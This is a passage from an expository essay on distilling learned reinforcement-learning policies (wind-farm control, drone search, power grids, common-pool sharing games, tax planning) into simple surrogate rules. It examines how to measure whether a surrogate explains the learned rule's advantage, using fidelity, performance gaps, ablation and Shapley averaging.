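The share is 1 if the surrogate matches the learned rule's performance, 0 if it matches the best baseline rule's, and negative if it does worse than that baseline.

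Bruninx and colleagues report enough figures to work this out for the wind farm. The price-threshold rule is the baseline, and *J* is the negative of the cost. The decision gap is the average difference between a rule's decisions and the learned rule's, as a share of the farm's capacity.

| Rule | Decision gap | Cost (€ per MW per quarter-hour) | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 | 0% |
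| Tree, up to 2 questions deep | 0.21 | 1.21 | 21% |
| Tree, up to 3 questions deep | 0.21 | 0.75 | 57% |
| Full formula | 0.18 | 0.36 | 88% |
| Formula with expert-approved terms | 0.19 | 0.63 | 67% |
| The same, weighted by profit | 0.19 | 0.58 | 71% |
| Learned rule | 0 | 0.21 | 100% |

The two trees differ from the learned rule by the same average amount, yet one keeps nearly three times as much of the advantage as the other. Restricting the formula to terms that experts could justify reduced the advantage by about a fifth, so some of the terms they removed were evidently useful. An explanation built this way may leave out the part of the policy that people hadn't thought of.

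The share of the advantage that a simple rule keeps also depends on the baseline. Bruninx and colleagues report that their final formula cuts costs by 82% compared with no control. Against that baseline, the formula keeps 88% of the advantage, and even the smallest tree keeps 67%.

If the learned policy's advantage is small, the share that a surrogate keeps is hard to measure. The Democratic AI rule's advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule was only about four percentage points of the vote. With about 1,770 votes, the standard error is at least 1.2 points, more than a quarter of that advantage. A surrogate tested on as many people could, by chance, seem to keep half or all of the advantage.

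Two rules can also reach the same score in different ways. A *behavioural signature* is a list of patterns that appear when a rule runs, such as how often it closes a fishery, how unequal incomes become, or what a player who contributes a quarter of their coins gets back. For each pattern *k*, the gap is

*Dₖ* = *Bₖ*(surrogate) − *Bₖ*(learned)

where *Bₖ* is the pattern's average over many runs. A surrogate for the Democratic AI rule might win just as many votes without withholding money from people who contribute little. The signature would reveal the difference, as long as the analysts had put that pattern on the list.

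*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) compares decision trees with the networks they were distilled from, which control five simulated drones searching a grid for three targets. The trees matched 97.9% of the networks' decisions. The chance of a collision was 0.3% in a formal model built from the trees and 0.2% when the networks flew the drones. But the drones found all three targets in 43.8% of cases under the trees, compared with 48.2% under the networks. About two thirds of the mismatches occurred in crowded areas, where coordination matters most.

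Surrogates can rank differently on different measures. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that rearranges the connections in a simulated power grid to prevent overloads. A single tree matched 78.3% of the network's preferred decisions, while a forest of 100 trees, which decide jointly, matched 63.3%. Yet both achieved about 139% of the network's improvement over doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the trees outperformed the network partly because it was only partly trained and still chose somewhat at random, while the trees always made the same choice in the same situation. If so, making the network always take its preferred action might have achieved some of the same improvement without a tree. In one scenario, however, the single tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

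Which gap matters depends on what the surrogate is for. A power company looking for a good controller would be happy with a tree that outperforms the original. But a surrogate that does well by making different decisions can't explain why the learned rule did well. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods like VIPER optimise for high scores at the expense of agreement with the original policy. On one task in the video game StarCraft II, VIPER's rules explained the network's behaviour only about 40% of the time.

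### How 99% can be worse than 60%

In a hypothetical bay, the harbour office decides on each of 200 days whether boats may fish. Under the baseline rule, the bay stays closed for the first ten days and boats land 80 tonnes a year. Under the learned rule, the bay opens on the first day but closes for two days in May, when the fish spawn in shallow water, and boats land 90 tonnes. Of the ten extra tonnes, one comes from opening ten days earlier and nine come from protecting the spawning fish, because their young grow up and the boats catch them in later years.

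An analyst distils the learned rule into "always open". The simple rule matches the learned one in 198 of 200 decisions, or 99%, and lands 81 tonnes. It keeps (81 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 10%, of the advantage.

In a second bay, the baseline rule again lands 80 tonnes and the learned rule 90, but the decision is whether to open the northern or the southern fishing ground. On 40 days a cold current drives the fish south, and the learned rule opens the southern ground. On the other 160 days the choice makes no difference, and the learned rule opens each ground 80 times in no useful pattern. The surrogate "south when the current is cold, otherwise north" matches only 40 + 80 = 120 of the 200 decisions, or 60%, but it lands 90 tonnes and so keeps the whole advantage over the baseline.

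An equation known as the performance-difference identity explains both results. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, traces it to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. For a situation *s* and a decision *a*, let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total score from then on if someone makes decision *a* once and the learned rule makes every decision after that. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected total if the learned rule makes all the decisions, including this one. The effect of the single decision is

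*g*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Reinforcement-learning papers call *g* the advantage, but it is a different quantity from a learned rule's advantage over a baseline. Over *T* decisions,

*J*(surrogate) − *J*(learned) = E[*g*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *g*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *g*(*s*_T, *a*_T)]

Here E means the average over runs in which the surrogate makes the decisions. To see why the formula holds, suppose the surrogate makes the first *k* decisions of a run and the learned rule makes the rest. Increasing *k* by one changes the expected total by the average effect of one more surrogate decision. As *k* goes from 0 to *T*, these changes add up to the difference in expected total between the two rules.

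Matching decisions lose nothing. The 80 mismatches in the second bay also lose nothing, because both grounds were equally good, but the two mismatches in the first bay lose nine tonnes. Bastani and colleagues proved that this can happen on any scale, with an example where a rule that matches almost every decision gets no reward and one that often differs gets nearly the maximum.

### Why small errors compound

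The situations in the identity are the ones the surrogate reaches. Suppose a surrogate has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 decisions. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, there would be one bad decision per run on average. But if the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and the surrogate never recovers, an average of 37 decisions per run will come at or after that mistake.

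Li and colleagues cite a general limit on the extra loss from plain copying. If a copy differs from the learned rule in at most a fraction *ε* of the situations that the learned rule reaches, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss over *T* steps is at most *T*²*ε*. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, this limit is 100, which is also the largest loss possible. According to Bastani and colleagues, the corresponding limit for DAgger is roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the learned rule takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger therefore helps much more when mistakes are easy to repair than when they do lasting damage, such as emptying the fishery.

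These limits are worst cases. For Farooq and Iqbal's drones, such a limit allows the chance of a collision to rise by 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The measured difference was 0.1 percentage points.

Compounding errors are a bigger danger when decisions are amounts, such as quotas or tax rates. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss from copying can grow exponentially with the number of steps in some ordinary-looking settings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors compound more mildly with discrete choices, such as open or closed. When decisions are amounts, a more sophisticated fitting procedure can't remove the problem in general, but collecting different data can help.

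Even so, Qian and colleagues, Bruninx and colleagues, and Dmitruka and Freivalds all trained their surrogates only on situations that the learned rule had reached. This is less risky for the wind farm, where each run lasts only 15 minutes. Qian and colleagues blame accumulating errors for the crashes of one surrogate, a linear formula for landing a simulated spacecraft.

Errors could compound in a surrogate for the Democratic AI rule too, because the players remember what they were paid even though the rule has no memory. If the surrogate underpays a generous player in the second round, that player may contribute less in the third, and the surrogate is then applied to a situation that would not have arisen under the learned rule.

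### When the tree has thousands of nodes

Farooq and Iqbal's high match came from very large trees. Reaching a decision took at most 15 questions, but each drone's tree contained about 1,800 questions and about as many final decisions. Raising the limit to 20 increased the match only from 97.9% to 98.3% and more than doubled the tree's size, to about 4,200 questions. With a limit of ten, the match fell to 91.2%.

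Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following a policy's calculation for one decision and reading the whole policy. A large tree is good for following one decision. If a drone turns left, an engineer can trace the 15 or fewer answers that led to the turn. But reading one drone's whole tree would take 30 hours at a minute for each final decision, and there are five drones. Even then, the reader probably could not predict what a drone would do in a new situation without looking it up. When Kohler and colleagues measured the length of the whole policy, they found that a small neural network could be more readable than a tree.

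Farooq and Iqbal call their full trees "verifiable artifacts", which seems right. They translated the trees into a form that software could check for properties such as a low risk of collision, without anyone having to understand the trees. For people to inspect, they recommend extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to dangerous situations. Such a piece may explain how the drones get into those situations, but not how they coordinate the search.

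A tree's readability also depends on whether people understand its questions, not just on its size. Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man can reach a decision in three questions, but the first is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and feature 13 is an unexplained number from inside a neural network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) notes that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its questions are about things they understand. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched only 78.2% of decisions when they used the drones' raw observations. The rest of the improvement came from 50 quantities that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

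Even large decision trees can perform much worse than the networks they replace. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* allowed trees of size up to 1,024, but a tree for a simulated running robot scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network. On the spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored higher than the network, 233 to 149.

A tree with thousands of nodes can explain individual decisions, and software can check it, but it doesn't explain the policy to a person. To do that, the surrogate must use terms the reader already understands and be short enough that, after reading it, they can predict what it will do.

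### Reproducing decisions and explaining success

A short surrogate with small gaps on all three measures may still use different information from the learned rule. In the power grid, Dmitruka and Freivalds found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. In their simulations, the two kinds of information usually led to the same decision. If the same connections occurred under a different electrical load, the decisions could differ, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may then do badly.

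Even a surrogate that used the same information and always made the same decision as the policy would only describe what the policy does, not why it works. In the first invented bay, "open every day except two in May" reproduces the learned rule and keeps the full ten-tonne advantage, but it doesn't mention spawning.

The short rule does make the reason easier to look for. The harbour office can see that the closure is one of only two differences from the baseline rule, so it can run the simulator without the closure, or with it moved to June, and measure how much the catch falls.

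## The common-pool experiments, where a simple rule was tested against the learned one

In the 2025 study of a shared resource, Koster and colleagues trained a neural network to divide a common pool, studied its decisions, and wrote a one-line substitute for it. They then had people play for money under the network and under the substitute. The Democratic AI team published no test of a short substitute for its learned rule.

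### A field of flowers

The game starts with a pool of 200 units, which the players know as flowers in a field run by a "manager". Each round, the manager offers some or all of the pool to four players. Each player returns part of what they are offered and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty.

If the manager hands out the whole pool every round, the players must return 1/1.4, or 71%, of it to keep the pool level. With a full pool of 200 units, the group then earns 57 units a round, or about 2,290 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 and the game is over. The total doesn't depend on how many players take part. One player who receives all 200 units and returns 71% of them earns the same 57 a round, while the other three get nothing and the Gini coefficient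 is 0.75.

The baseline rules all come from one formula. With *R* units in the pool, player *i* is offered

*eᵢ* = *w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *cᵢ*/*C*

where *cᵢ* is what the player returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned. The equal rule has *w* = 1, the proportional rule has *w* = 0 and the mixed rule has *w* = ½.

The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows a round in which four players are each offered 50 units and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 units returned grow to 58.8. In the next round, the equal rule would offer each player 14.7, while the proportional rule would offer them 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2. Under the proportional rule, the two players who returned nothing would then have nothing to return, so they could never earn another offer.

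The team trained virtual players on 537 earlier games and searched for the rule that maximised the group's total earnings over 40 rounds. The network receives the size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns, and it can leave part of the pool unallocated. Unlike the Democratic AI network, it has a memory of earlier rounds. The team also trained a version without memory, which was only slightly less effective, so memory was probably not the main source of the learned rule's success.

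### The first test on people

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Groups under the learned rule earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best baseline.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
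| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned rule | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The paper gives the 55% as a share of the 26 games that lasted, but no whole number of 26 games rounds to 55%, whereas 22 of all 40 games is exactly 55%. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules doesn't count in their favour, because most of those groups emptied the pool early and nobody earned much.

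### Probing the network

The learned rule responds to the size of the pool. Its offers were more equal when the pool was fuller, but that alone is weak evidence, because a pool is usually full when everyone has been returning a lot, and even the proportional rule makes equal offers when everyone returns the same amount. The team therefore ran simulated games in which they multiplied the pool size given to the network by factors between 0.1 and 6. When the network received a tenth of the true figure, its offers were about as unequal as the proportional rule's, and when it received an inflated figure, they became more equal.

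The team also measured exclusions, which begin when a player's offer drops below one unit. Players can only return whole units, so an excluded player has nothing to return. Exclusion is permanent under the proportional rule, but the learned rule typically excluded people for one to five rounds and then made them a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games that punishes a betrayal but soon forgives it.

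The published explanation, which describes exclusion as a penalty for free riders, accounts for only some of the exclusions. In the preprint's supplement, Koster and colleagues plot what players had returned just before they were excluded. Compared with the surrogate, the learned rule also excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount and so were not free riding in that round.

A third analysis used a regression to relate each offer to what the player returned in the four rounds before, the same round and the four rounds after. Under the proportional rule, offers were linked only to the return in the previous round, as they should be. Under the learned rule, they were linked most strongly to the return in the same round. Koster and colleagues infer that the learned rule's generous offers encourage people to return more.

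A simpler explanation is that nobody can return more than they were offered, so larger offers allow larger returns under any rule. Past returns fully determine the proportional rule's offers, so there is no remaining variation for same-round returns to explain. They only partly determine the learned rule's offers, and the remaining variation would correlate with same-round returns even if generosity didn't change anyone's behaviour. To test for coaxing, the team would have to vary the offers at random and see whether people return a larger *fraction* of a larger offer.

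### A surrogate in one line

Koster and colleagues built their surrogate from the first of these findings. It uses the baseline formula, but *w* now depends on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

They tried 101 exponents on the virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest earnings. With an exponent as high as 22, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal sharing (*w*) | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
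|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

A player who returned nothing therefore stays excluded until the pool reaches about 169 units. With an exponent of 1, the same player would be readmitted at a pool of 28 units, with an offer of one unit. Koster and colleagues found in simulation that letting players back in early didn't work, because the offers were too small for them to take a proper part in the game.

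Suppose the pool is full and each player is offered 50 units. Three players return 71% and the fourth keeps everything. The pool falls to 150, and the fourth player's next offer is 0.07 units. If the other three keep returning 71%, the pool stays at 150 and the fourth player stays out. If they return 80% instead, the pool grows to 168 and then to 188, and after missing two rounds the fourth player gets an offer of about 12. Letting the fourth player back in doesn't shrink the others' offers in the long run, because 150 units split among three players and 200 split among four are both 50 each.

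So the formula contains no instruction to punish or forgive anyone, but it still produces temporary exclusions. How long an exclusion lasts depends on how quickly the remaining players refill the pool.

### People play under both rules

Experiment 2 compared the proportional rule, the surrogate and the learned rule, with 40 groups under each. The learned rule and the surrogate produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, and the test found no difference between the two. Earnings were more equal under the surrogate than under the other two rules. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that the surrogate would do about as well as the learned rule, although the virtual players' training data included no games played under the surrogate. The data did include people playing under many fixed values of *w*, so the individual offers were not unusual.

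The team then used 990 games, including those from the first two experiments, to train new virtual players and a new learned rule. Unlike the first set, the new virtual players were trained on games played under high-performing rules. In Experiment 3, with 80 groups under each rule, the retrained rule produced higher earnings than the surrogate, while the surrogate again produced more equal earnings. The surrogate's exponent was still the one chosen with the first set of virtual players, so only the learned rule had benefited from the new data.

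The optimiser's objective was only the total, so it did not reward equality. When the team added a penalty for inequality to the objective in simulation, the gap between players narrowed but the total fell.

Experiment 4 tested whether the results would last as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row, each with at least 25 rounds and then a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Forty groups played under the retrained rule and 40 under the proportional rule. The proportional-rule groups received extra instructions explaining that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule but fell under the proportional rule.

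The paper compares earnings with rank-sum tests, which ask whether groups under one rule tend to rank above groups under another. The test statistic *z* can be converted into something easier to picture, the chance that a randomly chosen group under the first rule earned more than a randomly chosen group under the second:

chance ≈ ½ + *z* · √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 · *n*₁ · *n*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of groups. A chance of 50% means no difference.

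| Experiment | First rule | Second rule | *z* | Chance that the first group earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | Proportional | 3.25 | 71% |
| 2 | Learned | Proportional | 2.90 | 69% |
| 2 | Surrogate | Proportional | 2.52 | 66% |
| 3 | Retrained | Surrogate | 2.35 | 61% |
| 4, first game | Retrained | Proportional | 2.22 | 64% |
| 4, third game | Retrained | Proportional | 6.08 | 89% |

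By the same conversion, a randomly chosen group under the surrogate had more equal earnings than a randomly chosen group under the learned rule about 74% of the time in Experiment 2 and 76% in Experiment 3.

The team did not include the surrogate in Experiment 4, so there is no evidence on how it performs once players know it well. A player who keeps all 50 units when the pool is full gains 36 units over someone who keeps 29%, which is two and a half rounds of sustainable earnings. Whether keeping everything is worthwhile depends on how soon the others refill the pool, and experienced players might learn to judge this.

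### Does the surrogate's success explain the learned rule's?

Koster and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's performance "demonstrates that the key feature of a successful allocation mechanism" is the way equality varies with the available resources. The experiment supports part of this conclusion well. The surrogate differs from the proportional rule only in its changing weight, and real groups earned more under the surrogate. Adding a changing weight to a proportional rule therefore helps, at least when the experimenters also explain how the rule works.

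This tests whether the feature is enough to produce a good result, but not whether the learned rule succeeds because of it. The simple rule could easily have failed this test. A new drug may work differently from aspirin even if both relieve a headache equally well. The two rules do differ in whom they exclude, and the regressions show somewhat different relationships between their offers and past returns.

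In simulated rounds with all four players active, they returned close to the ideal 71% on average under both the learned rule and the surrogate, and far less under the equal and mixed rules. This makes it more plausible that the learned rule and the surrogate work in the same way, although they could produce the same level of returns through different mechanisms.

It is also unclear what the key feature is. Just before that conclusion, the paper lists four factors on which the learned rule's success "seems to hinge". The rule shares more equally when resources are abundant, excludes free riders when they are scarce, favours people who tend to replenish the pool, and imposes only brief penalties. The preprint reported the same four experiments but listed only two of these factors, the more equal sharing and the brief penalties. Both versions then name a single feature as the one the surrogate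 demonstrates.

The surrogate can't separate the four factors, because its formula produces all of them. When the pool is low, it pays according to returns, which excludes free riders and favours people who replenish the pool. When the pool fills up, it shares more equally, which ends the exclusions. To find out which of these matters, the team could have tested a rule that shares more equally as the pool grows but never readmits a free rider, and another that suspends free riders for three rounds regardless of the pool's size. They could also have tested the learned rule by running whole games in which the network always received the same pool size. For the test with false information, the team reported how the offers changed, but not whether groups earned less as a result.

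The finding of no difference in Experiment 2 is only weak evidence that the two rules were equally good. Suppose the learned rule's groups had really earned more 61% of the time, as the retrained rule's did in Experiment 3. With 40 groups under each rule, the test would have detected that advantage only about 38% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with equally good rules or with a moderate advantage for the learned one. To show that the rules were equivalent, the team would have needed to decide in advance the largest difference they considered unimportant, then rule out anything larger.

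### What the players knew

After Experiments 2 and 3, players rated the manager they had just played with. In Experiment 3, they rated the surrogate as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging contributions than the retrained rule, and were more willing to play with it again. Koster and colleagues call this surprising, given how much groups earned under the learned rule.

The players had received different instructions. Those under the surrogate read that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when there were many, and would favour the people who had reinvested most when there were few. Those under the learned rule read only that the manager aimed to have "all players make the maximum amount of money possible". This difference is probably part of why players found the surrogate easier to understand.

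The description of the learned rule may also have raised the wrong expectations. The optimiser maximised the group's total, which can be high even when one person gets most of it. A player who read that the manager was trying to enrich all players, and then spent four rounds excluded, could reasonably have rated it unfair.

The surrogate also produced more equal earnings, so its popularity has at least three possible causes: the explanation, the equality, and people's opinion of the rule itself. The questionnaire results don't separate their effects. Each participant played under only one kind of manager, so the ratings are weaker evidence of preference than the votes in the Democratic AI study, where everyone played under both rules before voting.

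The instructions could have affected earnings too. Players who know that a full pool brings excluded people back have a reason to refill it. Some of the surrogate's success in Experiments 2 and 3 may therefore come from the explanation.

The comparison is still fair in one sense, because a one-line rule can come with an explanation, unlike a neural network with memory. A government that chose the surrogate would get its explanation too. But to learn why the surrogate did well, the team would have needed another condition, in which groups played under the surrogate but read only about the manager's aim.

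### Fifty overlapping pools

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) later trained and distilled a rule for a similar problem on networks, in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. Their game has 50 simulated players with an average of four neighbours each. Every player is the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Cooperators contribute to all their pools, each pool grows by half up to a limit, and the rule divides it among its members. A player who becomes too poor can no longer cooperate. After each round, players compare their payoff with that of a random neighbour and are more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if it paid better.

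Equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional sharing kept about half the players cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The learned rule, whose objective was the players' average resources, brought cooperation close to 100% on scale-free networks, where a few players have many connections and most have few. The Gini coefficient there was about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues trained the network partly by having it imitate hand-written rules, including a version of Koster and colleagues' surrogate with an exponent of 13. Their result is therefore not fully independent support for the earlier finding by Koster and colleagues. Oin and colleagues counted a training run as successful if more than 90% of the players ended up cooperating.

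| Hand-written rules used in training | Network trained to imitate them? | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and surrogate | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| Equal, proportional and surrogate | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The imitation stopped halfway through training, so the final rule could then diverge from the surrogate. But the optimiser never found a good rule without imitating the surrogate first, so any resemblance between the two may be left over from the imitation.

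Oin and colleagues tested what the learned rule depends on by setting each of the network's inputs to zero in turn, in games where every player had the same number of neighbours. Removing the players' accumulated resources changed the allocations most, while removing their contributions had a weaker effect. The team also gave the network false figures for one player's resources, much as Koster and colleagues had done with the pool, and this systematically changed how unequal its allocations were.

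They then distilled the rule into a mixture of three simple ones: equal sharing, proportional sharing, and giving the whole pool to the player at its centre. The weights depend on the average resources of the pool's members, which the team divided into 14 ranges. Proportional sharing has the largest weight in every range, between 0.55 and 0.99. The mixture therefore allocates mainly according to contributions, which is odd because the learned rule responded more strongly to resources. Richer cooperators contribute more in this game, so resources and contributions usually go together. A rich player who contributes nothing is an exception, and in that case the mixture may be using different information from the learned rule.

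The surrogate's allocations differ from the learned rule's by an average of 0.007 of the pool per player, but by 0.07 in the poorest range, where players are closest to losing the ability to cooperate. With five players, 0.07 is about a third of an average share.

The weights also complicate the idea that equality should rise with resources. Equal sharing has its largest weight, 0.40, in the poorest range. The weight falls to 0.01 two ranges higher and rises again to only about 0.12 among the rich, where equal and proportional sharing are so similar that they are hard to separate in the fit. Koster and colleagues' surrogate does the reverse, sharing equally only when resources are abundant. A difference between the games could explain this, since players in the network game need their own savings to cooperate, while in the flower game the manager supplies whatever people return. Even so,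 a government that adopted "vary equality with resources" as a principle would not know whether to share more equally in good times or in bad.

For networks with hubs, Oin and colleagues built a second surrogate whose weights also depend on how many neighbours the player at the centre has. It protects the resources of poorly connected players and, in pools centred on hubs, shares more equally when resources are high. It has 46 rows of three weights each, while Koster and colleagues' surrogate has a single exponent.

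When the team tried the rules on new networks for 20,000 rounds, 100 times the length of a training game, the second surrogate did best overall. On scale-free networks its Gini coefficient was 0.281, close to the 0.284 that results when everyone cooperates and every pool is shared equally. The first surrogate did well only where all players had the same number of neighbours. The learned rule started well on two of the other types of network and then declined. The second surrogate averages the learned rule's decisions within each row, which may have removed erratic responses to unfamiliar situations. Because the second surrogate succeeded where the learned rule failed, its success there can't explain why the learned rule worked elsewhere.

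The players in all of these tests copy their neighbours by a fixed formula. They can't resent an unequal share or anticipate a rule they have read about. Oin and colleagues propose experiments with people as a next step, and *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) shows that such experiments are feasible. It tested a learned rule for recommending new connections, using 13 networks of 16 people each. At the end, 78% of players were cooperating, compared with 43% on networks that never changed.

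## Finding which parts of the model produce the advantage

A surrogate's success doesn't show why the learned rule performs better. The advantage might come from a feature of the rule, an assumption of the simulator, or the way the objective scores the outcome. To find out which, analysts have to change one of them and run the simulator again.

In the bay that closes every fourth year, the learned rule lost its advantage when the harbour office stopped the virtual skippers copying last year's landings. Suppose the advantage also disappears in two separate tests, one where the office removes the closures from the rule and one where it scores the recorded runs by their worst year instead of by average tonnage. The worst year scores zero whenever the bay closes. These results are compatible because the closures raise catches through the skippers' copying, and the higher catches count as a gain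 only because the original objective has no separate penalty for a year without income.

### Removing a feature or an input

Ablation means removing part of a system to see what it contributes. Researchers have to decide what to put in its place. If the office removes the closures, it still needs a quota for the fourth year. It could use the baseline rule's quota or the learned rule's average quota for open years, and the two choices may give different estimates of what the closures contribute.

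Analysts can also leave the rule unchanged and alter its inputs, either by freezing one at a constant or by supplying false values, as Koster and colleagues did with the size of the pool. But false values can create situations that would never arise, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Setting an input to zero can also mislead, because in a rule that divides money, zero savings means that a player is penniless, not that the figure is missing. Analysts can reduce this problem by using a value from another run, which is at least a value that occurs.

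Freezing an input shows whether one particular rule relies on it. To test whether any rule needs that input to do as well, analysts can run the optimiser again without it. Suppose a fishing rule uses both the total weight and the mean weight of the fish, and freezing the mean weight cuts the catch by a tenth. That rule evidently relied on mean weight. But if a new rule trained without mean weight catches just as much as the original did, the advantage didn't require it.

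### When two features work together

Suppose a learned rule for sharing a common pot has two unusual features. It applies sanctions, paying almost nothing to people who contribute little, and it has progressive shares, paying more to people who started with less. Analysts run the simulator with each combination and get these scores:

| | Without progressive shares | With progressive shares |
|---|---|---|
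| Without sanctions | 100 | 102 |
| With sanctions | 104 | 120 |

The full rule scores 120, which is 20 points above the baseline. Removing only the sanctions lowers the score from 120 to 102, which suggests that they contribute 18 points. Removing only the progressive shares lowers it from 120 to 104, which suggests that they contribute 16. These estimates add up to 34 points, more than the total gain of 20. Adding each feature to the baseline by itself gains 4 and 2 points respectively, which add up to far less than 20.

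The two features interact, which causes the discrepancy. Of the 20 points, 14 (20 − 4 − 2) appear only when both features are present. Removing either feature loses all 14, so the removal tests count them twice, while tests that add one feature at a time miss them.

Shapley averaging, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, makes the numbers add up. Analysts imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each feature adds:

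contribution of feature *i* = average over all orders of [score with *i* and everything before it − score with only what came before it]

Sanctions add 4 points if they come first and 18 if they come second, for an average of 11. Progressive shares add 2 or 16, for an average of 9.

| Method | Sanctions | Progressive shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the baseline | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove from the full rule | 18 | 16 | 34 |
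| Shapley average | 11 | 9 | 20 |

With two features, Shapley averaging splits the 14 shared points equally. This is a convention for sharing credit, and nothing in the simulator assigns half of the interaction to the sanctions. The method also takes much more computation as features are added, because ten features have 1,024 combinations and each one needs its own runs.

Different causal mechanisms could produce the same four scores, so these numbers don't show which one is at work. Perhaps poorer players can't afford to contribute until progressive shares give them some money, and sanctions then give them a reason to contribute it. Or perhaps sanctions make richer players contribute more but drive poorer players out of the game, and progressive shares keep the poorer players in. In the first case, the extra contributions under the full rule come from poorer players; in the second, they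 come mostly from richer ones. Analysts could tell the two cases apart by recording how much each player contributes, but not by dividing the 20 points differently.

### A tax planner and a known answer

It helps to know that the optimiser works before looking for the source of an advantage. In their tax study, Zheng and colleagues first tested their optimiser in an economy where theory already gives the best taxes. Each of 100 simulated workers chooses once how much to work and earns an hourly wage that depends on skill. The planner taxes these incomes and shares the revenue equally. No worker's choice affects what another worker can earn.

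In such an economy the Saez formula gives the best marginal tax rate at each income *z*:

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) · *e*(*z*))

*G* is the average importance the objective gives to people who earn more than *z*, so it is low when the planner cares mostly about the poor. *a* is larger when few people earn more than *z* compared with the number who earn about *z*. *e* is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra coin.

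The optimiser arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula, with no significant difference in welfare. That is good evidence that the search can find a best tax when one exists. It can't confirm the results in more complicated economies, where nobody knows the best tax.

### Why the planner beat the formula elsewhere

In the more complicated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. The most skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell. With ten workers, the learned tax beat the Saez formula by 2% on the welfare measure and 8.6% on the product of equality and productivity, less than the 8% and 12% reported for four workers.

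With four workers, the learned tax took the largest share of extra earnings from incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and much less from incomes just below or above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that they can give an intuitive explanation of why the formula falls short, but not of their schedules.

Their main example of the interactions that the formula leaves out is the tax bracket from 204 to 510 coins, which only the most skilled builder reaches. When the rate in this bracket is higher, that builder buys less wood and stone, prices and trade fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though they never pay that rate.

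The elasticity provides a second piece of evidence. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from simulated incomes in the usual way and got about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when they assumed a value of about 3. A higher elasticity lowers the tax rate that the formula gives. For example, if 1 − *G* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, raising *e* from 0.87 to 3 lowers the rate from 22% to 8%. The best value therefore implies that taxes do much more harm than the workers' measured responses suggest, which fits the idea that some of the harm spreads through trade. Zheng and colleagues used this best value when they compared the formula with the learned tax, so a poor estimate of the elasticity can't explain the gap.

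One test would be to switch off trade and see whether the advantage disappears. The economy with the known answer has no trade and no advantage, but it also has no map, no later years and 100 workers instead of four, so any of these differences could help explain why the advantage is absent.

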